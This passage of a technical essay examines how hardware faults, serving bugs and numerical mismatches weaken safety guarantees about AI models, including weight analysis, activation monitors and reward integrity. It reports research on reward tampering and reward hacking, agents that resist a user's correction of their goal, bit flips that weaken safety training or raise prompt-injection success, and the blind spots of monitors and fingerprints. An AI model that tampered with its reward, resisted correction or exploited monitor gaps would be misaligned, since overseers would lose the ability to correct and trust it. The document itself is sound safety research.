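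The last step, sampling, in which the server picks a token, can go wrong even if every score is right. In August and September 2025, several of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of bugs in the company's serving systems. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The company's fuller account that month covered three bugs, one of them in compiled code for its chips. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens. During the incident, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Inspecting Claude's weights would not have revealed a sampling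 bug, because the weights were not at fault.

All of these problems would occur on perfect chips. The chips faithfully execute a program, but it isn't the program that the researchers analysed, or it leaves open a detail such as the number format. Hardware faults are an additional problem, and they can strike at every stage:

| Where the fault strikes | What it changes | How long the effect lasts |
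|---|---|---|
| Loading or conversion | A weight on its way into memory | Every answer until someone reloads the model |
| Compilation | The program that runs the model | Every answer on every machine that uses the compiled program |
| Memory | A stored weight | Every answer until someone reloads the model |
| Arithmetic | An intermediate result | Usually one answer, though a defective chip can repeat the error |
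| Sampling | The choice of a token | The rest of that answer |

*ReaLM* (2025), a study of errors in language models, assumes that error-correcting codes handle memory faults and examines only arithmetic errors. That assumption is mostly reasonable for weights already in memory, but the codes can't correct a weight that was already wrong when it was stored, for instance because a defective core made a mistake while converting it to 8 bits.

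A software bug is usually the same on every machine that runs the program, so engineers can reproduce it and remove it everywhere with one fix. But a hardware fault may affect only one machine out of thousands, and testing the others will not reveal it.

### The same request, different answers

Karvonen and colleagues report that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers in 2025 when it gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which a server always takes the highest-scoring token. The chips worked correctly, but a server handles requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the GPU adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

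Thinking Machines also showed how to fix this, with GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang have adopted the approach.

*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measures how much the ordinary routines affect a model's answers and how well the new ones work. Rane asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 3,380 questions at temperature zero. Restarting the server changed the text of 24.56% of answers and the correctness of 1.38%. Sending the questions in a different order changed the text of 29% and the correctness of 1.72%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. In one case, after Rane turned on a time-saving feature that shouldn't affect the output, the model added one word while restating a maths problem and then answered 13 instead of 26.

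With the fixed-order routines, restarts and reordering changed nothing, and the server was only about 4% slower. Storing the weights in 8 bits still changed more than half the texts and the correctness of 3.43% of answers. A fixed order makes results repeatable, but the 8-bit model still computes a different function from the 16-bit one.

Researchers could therefore make step 2 much safer by analysing the model as the company serves it, with the same number format and compiled code and a fixed order of addition. Any difference between their copy and the server's would then be evidence of a bug or fault, as it was in ByteDance's training jobs.

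### Random bit flips in language models

Several groups have flipped bits at random to see what a hardware fault might do to a model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. They gave each bit a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed near its normal level in most of the 500 trials, but in 26 trials it rose above 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

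Liu and Chen then examined some of the catastrophic trials and found single bit flips that were each enough to wreck the model. The flips they traced were in weights that multiply one unusually large internal value, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed below 0.2. The error in the weight is multiplied by that value, so the same flip caused about 30 times as much error there as it would have in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring value.

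The fault rate in this experiment is far higher than any working server would experience. The model has about 85 million weights of the type they corrupted, or 680 million bits, so each trial flipped about 200,000 bits at once. The results can still give a rough idea of what one flip would do. Suppose that every catastrophic trial was due to a single critical bit. If the model has n such bits, the chance that at least one of them flips in a trial is

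*1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n.*

For this to equal 26 out of 500, n must be about 180. A single random flip would then have about a one in four million chance of hitting a critical bit.

That number is reassuring, but it applies to a small model in one number format. Nobody knows whether critical bits become rarer or more common as models grow, and the format probably matters a lot. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in three open models and found that in float16, a 16-bit format, certain exponent bits account for most of the severe damage. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.01 in this format turns it into about 655, whereas flipping the last bit changes it by less than 0.00001. An 8-bit integer weight can't change that much, because the format limits its size. Faults also did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than later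 in the answer.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with 27 to 30 billion parameters, as tool-using agents. In each run, they flipped two random bits of one weight. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at controlling smart-home devices fell from 75.6% to 71.4% on average, so one bad weight can matter even in a model with 27 billion. They chose double flips because error-correcting memory repairs single ones. But the usual codes also detect double flips, so a real server would normally report an error rather than keep using the bad weight.

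These experiments measure what happens after a flip, but flips may be rare in a deployed model. A copy of a model running on eight chips uses about 70,000 chip-hours a year. At one detected corruption per one to four million chip-hours, it has about a 2% to 7% chance of a corruption in that year, and many of these corruptions would be temporary arithmetic errors that don't change the weights. A company with 1,000 such copies would have a corruption every 5 to 21 days.

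### Typical behaviour and missing mechanisms

A fault can void the result of a weight inspection or only weaken it, depending on what the researchers concluded. Suppose they concluded that a model refuses about 98% of dangerous requests. Small numerical differences will change some individual answers, but Rane's results suggest that most of the changes will cancel out. A single transient arithmetic error among millions of answers would not visibly change the percentage.

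Even claims about averages are unreliable when the test is small. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with different types and numbers of GPUs and different batch sizes. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the 30 problems. A small rounding difference has many chances to change the outcome of a long chain of reasoning. When the team used 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in that test disappeared.

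A claim that a mechanism is absent covers every input, so one altered component can make it false without changing the average score.

Rubey and colleagues tested how faults affect an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Averaged over many random faults, the attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% without faults. The team then picked one fault that had made an attack succeed and replayed it across the whole benchmark. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in a group of tasks set in the messaging service Slack. The agent still completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% before, so an operator who checked only task performance would not have noticed a problem. Because the researchers picked this fault for its bad effect, the result shows that such faults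 exist but not how common they are.

A random bit flip is much more likely to disable a mechanism in a model than to create one. A working backdoor needs many weights to have the right values together, and a stray particle won't produce that combination. The conclusion that a model has no circuit for recognising a trigger phrase is therefore fairly safe from random faults. The conclusion that a model never follows hidden instructions is less safe, because it may depend on a mechanism that suppresses the behaviour, and one fault might disable that mechanism. Researchers who report that a behaviour is absent could usefully say whether the model lacks the mechanism for it or suppresses it.

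A claim that a model lacks some behaviour can also be wrong if the model runs at a different numerical precision. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this with an image network whose hidden behaviour switched on at only one precision. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such behaviour by accident, so this is mainly a concern when the supplier of the weights is untrustworthy.

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues note in *LM-Fix* (2025) that someone who can choose which bits to flip can also weaken a model's safety training by flipping only a few.

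### Can operators tell that the weights have changed?

Some faults are easy to notice. In experiments by Rubey and colleagues, a damaged model sometimes repeated one token until it reached its length limit. Other faults led to fluent answers and valid commands with a wrong number in them. Anthropic's bugs lasted for weeks even though they affected far more requests than a single bad chip would, and Anthropic credited users' reports with helping to isolate them.

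A checksum can show that a weights file is intact, but it doesn't check the numbers that the server later produces from the file. LM-Fix, a system by Tahmasivand and colleagues, tests the running model instead. It feeds in a fixed text of about 200 tokens, has the model produce one more token, and compares the final layer's output with a stored reference. Any difference means that some weight or calculation has changed. LM-Fix detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and it added roughly 1% to 8% to the running time. The server can run the test after each prompt and hold back the answer until the model passes.

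LM-Fix treats any difference as damage, so it needs a server that always adds in the same order during the test. Otherwise, ordinary rounding differences would cause false alarms.

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) point out in *BitFlipScope* that LM-Fix misses flips with little effect on the output and that a single test text may leave some weights unused. These gaps hardly matter for a claim about typical behaviour, but they matter more for a claim that a behaviour never occurs, because a flip with no effect on the test text might have a large effect on a rare, untested input. A defective chip that fails only on particular numbers, like Facebook's core 59, could also pass the test every time.

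BitFlipScope is designed to locate the damage. If the operator has a clean copy of the model, the system gives both copies the same input, finds the block of layers where their internal values start to differ, and compares checksums of a few sets of weights there to find the altered ones. This avoids reading billions of weights. Without a clean copy, it scales each block's contribution up and down by as much as 40% and looks for a block where this has an unusually large effect on the model's error.

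The operator can then restore the original weights, if a clean copy exists, or turn down the damaged block. Turning down the block may bring back most of the model's ordinary performance, but the model then computes yet another function that the researchers never analysed.

### Reading activations on the serving machine

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by monitoring the running model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Activations read on the serving machine reflect the weights as they are after loading, conversion and any memory fault. A program that reads them there could detect a damaged model while it is running, and researchers would no longer need to assume that the server's weights match the file.

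Monitoring the running model's activations is an improvement on inspecting its stored weights, but the monitor has to be designed to detect particular patterns. Researchers usually learn which pattern of activations goes with which behaviour by studying a copy of the model that runs correctly. A fault that changes the behaviour may also change the pattern, and then the monitor may miss the changed behaviour. The monitor also runs on a chip that might be defective.

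Reading the activations can also change the computation. Google's compiler merges many operations into one routine and keeps the intermediate numbers inside the chip, where other programs can't see them. Engineers often have to split the routine to read these numbers. Cano and colleagues describe a bug in which the compiler left out a step that should have rounded numbers to 16 bits, so a subtraction always gave zero. When engineers split the routine to investigate, the chip wrote the numbers to memory in 16 bits, which restored the rounding and made the bug disappear. The engineers eventually found the bug by pausing the chip and reading its registers without altering the program.

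Even perfect readings of the activations don't cover sampling, which happens afterwards. If a bug prevents the server from choosing the most likely token, the activations for the text so far still look normal. Karvonen and colleagues make a related point about fingerprints, which are compressed records of activations that a server sends with its answer. A trusted machine can recompute the fingerprints to check that the server ran the right weights, and it needs only two tokens to detect a secret switch to 4-bit weights. But someone could write any text, run it through the correct model and produce valid fingerprints, so valid fingerprints don't show that the model generated the text.

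Activations also exist only for inputs the model has received. If a monitor detects no activity in a mechanism across a million conversations, that is good evidence about typical behaviour. But to conclude that the mechanism is absent, researchers still have to use the weights to predict what the model would do with inputs nobody has sent, which again assumes that the server computes the function they analysed.

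## What does reward integrity assume about hardware?

Many AI systems get their weights partly through reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and changes its behaviour to get higher ones. To argue that it will learn the right task, a designer has to argue that the numbers are right. Three values can come apart:

- the intended reward, which the designer would give after judging the situation correctly;
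- the computed reward, which the reward program outputs;
- the received reward, which the learning algorithm uses.

The intended reward and the computed reward can differ even on perfect hardware. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. Hardware faults in the processor that runs the reward program can widen this gap. Faults can also occur in the reward channel, the physical and software path by which a reward reaches the learning algorithm, so that the received reward differs from the computed one.

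### The assumption written out

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that this raises its expected reward, has an explicit version of the assumption. In one example, Schmidhuber supposes that only external input can change bits 17 and 18 of the machine's memory. Let R(t₁, t₂) be the total reward between times t₁ and t₂. The axiom is:

*If bits 17 and 18 hold 11 at time t₂, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3.*

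The axiom omits the condition about external input and counts whatever the two bits hold. Suppose the environment sends 01, which carries no reward, and a bit flip turns it into 11. The total goes up by 3, and this increase is valid under the machine's own definition of reward. If both bits stick at 1, the total goes up by 3 in every remaining cycle.

The false assumption also gives some protection. A machine that takes it as an axiom can't prove that any program of its own would set those bits, so it has no reason to try, even on a chip where a Rowhammer attack (repeatedly reading nearby memory) would flip them. If the designer replaces the axiom with an accurate, probabilistic description of the chip, the machine may be able to prove that the attack raises its expected reward.

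### When observed rewards can be false

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues add a corruption function C. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

*O(s) = C(s, R(s)).*

In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward of 1. The observed reward C(s, r) in that state is 1 whatever the true reward r is, while in an uncorrupted state C(s, r) = r.

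An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" includes a "no free lunch" theorem showing that if any reward function and any corruption function is possible, no agent can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a world has true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, and corruption function C(s, x), its mirror image has true reward 1 − R(s) and corruption function C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). In the mirror world the agent observes C′(s, 1 − R(s)), which equals C(s, R(s)), so the two worlds look identical and the agent behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If it earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. The robot can't tell whether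 the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

A designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where the designers built the agent, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even under these assumptions, an agent facing n risky states can lose 1 − 1/n of reward per step in the worst case, which is close to the maximum. This holds even if the agent treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, and the environment is easy to explore and full of good states. The agent sees each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation that could reveal an inflated reward.

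Giving the agent feedback about a state while it is in other states solves this problem. Suppose two states have rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second can't tell whether the true pair is (0, 1), (0, 0) with the second state corrupt, or (1, 1) with the first corrupt. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and sees (0, 1) both times, then (0, 1) must be right, because any other true pair would require both states to be corrupt. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe it from a safe state or from more than 2q states, because at most q of those observations can be wrong. Such feedback might come from a person who evaluates situations afterwards, or from an expert's actions.

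The result applies to a wet sensor, where the error depends on where the agent is, but not to a processor like Facebook's core 59, where the error depended on the numbers in the calculation. If such a core computed the rewards, it could give the same wrong value for a situation no matter where the agent was when it queried the reward, and a majority vote would return that value. The votes would have to come from different processors, and the processor counting them would have to count correctly.

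### Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) drop the "secure feedback assumption" that the observed reward always matches the true one, and they name hardware failure as one way it can be false. In their simulated world, the distance between two blocks along one axis represents the reward, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block resembles a transient fault, because the next write puts it back in place, while moving the other resembles a permanent fault, because every later reading is off by the same amount.

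In one task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An agent that learned from the reward stored in the blocks went straight to them and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Another agent received a rating for each possible action, also through the blocks, and always chose the highest. It gathered apples until it was close enough to the blocks to change the ratings immediately. A third agent, which learned by imitating a demonstrator, left the blocks alone.

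According to Kumar and colleagues, one limitation of REALab is that agents can't alter their own source code or internal activations. The simulated world includes the reward but not the computer running the agent, so the platform doesn't model faults in the learner.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) looks for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. It uses diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. The proposed designs remove the paths that would let the agent gain by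 tampering, but each design relies on the agent's own program running correctly.

| Design | What has to stay intact | What a lasting fault there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the current reward function | The stored function | The agent pursues a different goal |
| Infer the intended reward from the user's data | The rule for interpreting the data | The agent draws wrong conclusions from honest data |
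| Use the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | The safe policy and the prediction of its results | The agent adopts the wrong function |
| Base rewards on the agent's beliefs, not its raw observations | The model that produces the beliefs | Beliefs and rewards go wrong together |

An agent can judge the future by its current reward function in two ways, and hardware faults affect them differently. In the first, the agent considers how a changed function would alter its later actions, so it protects the function it has. This is useful before a fault, but after a bit flip has changed the function, the agent protects the changed one. In the second, the agent plans as if its current function would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to protect or change that function.

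Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that rewards rocks. An agent that protects this function avoids the user, who would correct it, and collects rocks, while one that lets the user correct it collects diamonds. A hardware fault could also produce the wrong starting function, so an engineer who expects faults would probably benefit more from an agent that accepts correction, together with ordinary memory protection for the function.

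### Corruption that learning averages out and corruption it finds

In these diagrams, no arrow leads from the agent's action to a cosmic ray, so the agent can't gain by planning to cause one. But an agent could gain from faults that its actions can trigger, even if it is a simple learner that doesn't plan.

Suppose an agent can take 1,000 actions. The best has a true reward of 0.9, and one bad action has a true reward of 0. The agent tries actions at random, keeps an average reward for each, and eventually settles on the action with the highest average.

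If every reward has a one in a thousand chance of arriving as 1 whatever the action, an action with true reward r averages 0.999r + 0.001, so ranking the actions by average reward gives the same order as before. With enough trials the agent still settles on the best action, even though one reward in a thousand is false.

Now suppose the channel is perfect except that the bad action always makes the reward arrive as 1. While the agent is choosing at random, one reward in a thousand is false, as before. But the bad action has the highest average reward, so the agent settles on it. From then on every reward is false, and the agent earns nothing of value. An engineer who measured the fault rate early in training would have found the same figure in both cases.

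Averaging works in the random case partly because a false reward can't exceed 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit changes 0.6 to about 2 × 10^38. One such reward would still dominate the average after a million more trials, so a designer who relies on averaging must also cap the rewards the learner accepts.

### What bit errors do to a learner

Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, flipped bits in the memory of agents learning to cross a grid without falling into traps. One agent kept its estimates in a table and the other used a neural network, both with 8-bit numbers. The team repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Flips at a low rate early in training made almost no difference, and in a few cases they helped, which the researchers attribute to extra exploration. Late flips,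 or flips at a high rate, did much more harm. Given further training, both agents recovered from flips in the 900th episode, but the table-based one took about twice as long.

The network tolerated up to 0.7% of bits being permanently stuck at 0, but having 0.2% stuck at 1 noticeably degraded its training. Most of its weights were small and contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 1 was more likely than a bit stuck at 0 to change a weight, and to make it larger.

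Engineers sometimes accept bit errors in exchange for lower power use. Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *BERRY*, studied simulated drones whose processors run at a voltage too low for reliable memory. Each chip then has faulty cells in fixed places, so repeating a calculation doesn't help. During training, they computed each update twice, once with clean weights and once with flipped bits, and used both results. They averaged success rates over 500 patterns of faulty cells:

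| Share of bits in error | Ordinary training | Training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The drone's network takes up 1.1 megabytes, so even the 0.01% row means roughly 900 wrong bits at once. In both studies the errors affected stored estimates, weights or activations, not the rewards. The studies show that a learner can tolerate a good deal of random damage to what it has learned, as long as the rewards still favor the right behavior.

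*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied language model training on real defective hardware. It paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one running exactly the same training. This was ordinary training on text, without rewards, but reinforcement learning changes the weights through similar calculations. In any one step, the errors changed the gradient (the direction and size of the update) by at most 5.1% of its length.

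During training from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine there was no difference until step 450, and then the weights quickly began to drift. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and the shape of the loss surface then causes the further drift.

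A different path is usually harmless. When the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than they did when the order of the training data changed. But on one reading-comprehension task, loss jumped suddenly on three machines. On two of them, the model had time to recover. On the third, the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 90.79% on healthy hardware. As in the grid experiments, a late fault did more damage because less training followed it.

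Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into matrix multiplications while training a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps, at rates well above those of real systems. In the first experiment, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the model's loss. Flipping the sign bit of an input had no measurable effect, presumably because each input is one term among a great many. Faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, were the most harmful and could raise the gradient's size from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19. Recomputing the latest step after detecting such an event largely repaired the damage.

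### The right reward for the wrong probabilities

Even a correct reward can produce a wrong update if the training system uses the wrong probability for the answer the model gave. Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning usually use one fast program, such as vLLM, to generate answers and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights and should in principle compute the same probabilities, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes how small numerical differences between them bias the gradient. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap in a token's probability is small, but that for extreme tokens it can reach 1.0, the largest gap possible.

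To see the bias, suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and both deserve a reward of 1. Training should favour neither. The updating program gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampling program writes A 60% of the time. In the simplest learning rule, each answer pushes the score of A by its reward times (1 − 0.5) if the answer was A, and by its reward times (0 − 0.5) if it was B. The average push is

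*0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.*

The model learns to prefer A although every reward was correct. Many systems subtract the average reward first, which removes the bias in this example but not in general. The usual correction multiplies each push by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, here 0.5/0.6 for A and 0.5/0.4 for B, which brings the average push to 0. Engineers often cap or discard extreme ratios so that a few tokens don't dominate. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applying the ratio token by token corrects the choice of the next token but not the difference in how often the two programs would have produced the text before it.

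If nobody corrects the mismatch, training can become unstable or collapse, as *FP8-RL* (2026) notes. Even with a corrected gradient, weights tuned for the updating program are not necessarily the best ones for the program that serves users. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls this the deployment gap and proposes using a 16-bit format with finer rounding in both programs. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the numerical gap, which stays roughly constant during training, from the gap that opens when the sampler is still using older weights.

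Like the bugs in model-serving software, this mismatch can arise on perfect chips.

### When the sign is wrong

Flipping the sign of one input to a large matrix multiplication may have no effect, but the sign of the reward determines what the whole system learns. In 2019, OpenAI reported that a bug had flipped the sign of the reward in its code for training a language model on human preferences. The bug also reversed a penalty that kept the text close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent. Human raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

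This was a software error, and a random hardware fault is much less likely to reverse the rewards. Reversing one reward has little effect, and reversing all of them requires corrupting something that every reward depends on, such as a stored multiplier. A cluster of 100,000 chips might have up to about 900 corruptions a year. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and errors land on random bits, the chance of hitting one particular bit is around one in a hundred trillion per year. A defective core that repeatedly gets one calculation wrong would be a more plausible cause.

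Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that some outcomes, worse than everyone dying quickly, are bad enough to justify guarding against even very small probabilities of them. A powerful AI that maximises V, a complete description of what people value, differs by only a sign from one that maximises −V, which would seek out whatever people would hate most. He wants designs in which no single error of this kind could produce the worst case.

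Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy term, W, so that the AI maximises V + W. W ranks some meaningless event, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string on it, as the worst thing that can happen. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of the total, the AI fills the universe with such papers, which is no worse than killing everyone and making paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. The AI could work out that the papers are a danger only because W mentions them, and delete W from its successor. The decoy also protects only against a reversal of the whole sum. If the fault reverses V before the program adds W, the AI maximises −V + W, so it avoids the papers and pursues the outcome V ranks worst.

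Another trick is to have the AI maximise X × U, where U runs from 0 to 1 and X is a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. Maximising the product gives U = 1 with X = 1, and minimising it gives U = 1 with X = −1, so a reversed sign changes only X. But this design, too, fails if an error reverses only one part of U, such as the part about suffering. An AI that can rewrite itself might also fix X at 1 and then remove it as unnecessary.

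Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave out the information that would identify the worst outcomes. An early AI with a limited task would not have a full description of human values, and the people labelling its examples would give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. Reversing the sign would then not single out the worst outcomes. OpenAI's accident supports this on a small scale. The raters' scores marked one kind of text as especially bad, so the system learned to produce that kind when the sign was reversed. If all unacceptable text had received the same low score, the system would probably still have produced bad text, but the reversed reward would have favored that kind less strongly.

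The principle rules out learning human values in general as a goal for early systems, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of the same text, points out that an AI built this way would be indifferent between extinction and something worse, and wouldn't understand a severely ill person who begs to die. Another reader doubts that the separation is possible, because learning what people value means comparing it with what they don't. This second objection seems stronger now than in 2017, since language models learn from text that describes human suffering in detail. Designers probably can't prevent a model from learning such distinctions, though they can still leave them out of the reward.

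For most systems, it would take less work to make a reversed sign harder to produce and easier to notice. Yudkowsky says that for ordinary catastrophes, preventing the errors is plausibly the best anyone can do.

### Faults that look like success

Papers on reward corruption are unusually explicit about their assumptions for the reward channel, but much less explicit about those for the learner. Schmidhuber states the condition on his two bits, and Kumar and colleagues model feedback that physical events can change. But in the corrupted-reward model, REALab and the causal diagrams, the agent's own program always runs as written.

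A fault's effect depends mainly on how long it lasts and whether the agent can repeat it. A single false reward of limited size hardly affects a claim about what the agent learns on average. That claim can be invalid if the reward function is lastingly changed or if the agent finds an action that repeatedly triggers a false reward.

Operators are likely to miss the faults that matter most, because they watch for the reward to rise, and a fault that raises the received reward looks like progress. A reward with its sign reversed also rises during training, because the learner is maximising the reversed number. Comparing the value written to the channel with the value read from it, as REALab does to measure tampering, would catch corruption in transit but not a reward that was wrong before it was written. Catching that requires recomputing a sample of rewards on another machine and reading the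 model's outputs.

Trial and error can also select answers that trigger hardware faults, even without an attacker or any intention on the agent's part. Kumar and colleagues consider the feedback in many current systems secure because the agent's actions can't reach the machines that compute it. Keeping the agent's code off those machines prevents attacks such as Rowhammer. But the agent's answers are still the reward program's input. If the processor that scores them has a defect like core 59's, and some unusual answer makes it return too high a score, training will reinforce that answer each time the agent produces it.

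## How can a guarantee be restated with a fault probability?

Engineers can't prove that a chip will follow its hardware model, but they can estimate how often it won't, and a safety argument can use that estimate in place of the assumption. Let H mean that the hardware executes the program faithfully while it handles one query, and let "harm" be the event that the argument was meant to exclude. Harm happens either with H or without it, so

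*P(harm) = P(H) × P(harm given H) + P(H fails) × P(harm given H fails).*

P(H) is at most 1, so leaving it out gives a simpler bound that is never too low:

*P(harm) ≤ P(harm given H) + P(H fails) × P(harm given H fails).*

The safety argument gives P(harm given H), which is 0 for a proof that harm never happens and a small number for a statistical analysis. Measurements of fault rates give P(H fails). The probability that a fault leads to harm is usually a guess. Setting it to 1 never underestimates it, but then the bound can't be lower than P(H fails).

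### A floor under very small risks

Suppose an analysis of a language model concludes that a catastrophic output has a probability of at most 10^-15 per query. Suppose also that an undetected fault touches a query with probability 10^-9 and turns that query catastrophic with probability 10^-4. The hardware term is

*10^-9 × 10^-4 = 10^-13,*

a hundred times the figure in the analysis. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, the analysis alone allows one catastrophic output in about 2,700 years. With the hardware term, the bound allows one in 27 years. A better analysis of the model wouldn't help. Even if it lowered its own figure to 10^-20, the total would stay at 10^-13.

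The fleet studies report faults per chip-hour, so the per-query figure of 10^-9 requires a conversion. At one corruption per million chip-hours, a query that uses one chip for 3.6 seconds has a one in a billion chance of being corrupted. This assumes that each corruption affects a single query. If one corruption in a thousand changes a stored weight, and the bad weight stays in use for a million queries, the average corruption affects about a thousand queries and the probability per query rises to about 10^-6.

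Engineers could replace the guess of 10^-4 with a measurement by injecting faults into a copy of the model and counting the catastrophic outputs. If they inject 30,000 faults and see no catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the probability of a fault causing one is below about 10^-4, because (1 − 10^-4)^30,000 is about 0.05. Showing that the hardware term is below 10^-15 would take about three million such trials. The injected faults would also have to resemble real ones.

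*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same decomposition to mistakes in arguments. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The correction matters only when the claimed risk is very small. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but makes little difference to a risk of 10%.

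Most claims of a risk this small probably omit a larger risk than hardware faults, which is the chance that the argument itself is wrong. From retraction rates, Ord and colleagues infer that more than one paper in a thousand has a serious flaw. If the analysis in the example has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and a wrong analysis leaves a risk of 10^-9 per query, the possible mistake contributes 10^-12, ten times the hardware term. Nobody can count the undiscovered flaws in a particular argument the way companies can count hardware faults. The risks also accumulate differently, because a flaw in the argument affects every query, while each query brings a new chance of a hardware fault, as each generation of self-modifying agents did.

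### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Researchers have begun to estimate small probabilities of this kind for language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that receive inputs from a known distribution and always output the highest-scoring token. They tried to estimate a model's probability of outputting a particular token when it is between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which is too low to measure by random sampling.

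Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and weights each one by how likely it was to arise naturally. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and uses it to calculate how often the token would score highest. In one version of activation extrapolation, they split each internal state into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombined parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations. Importance sampling did better overall, and both beat random sampling.

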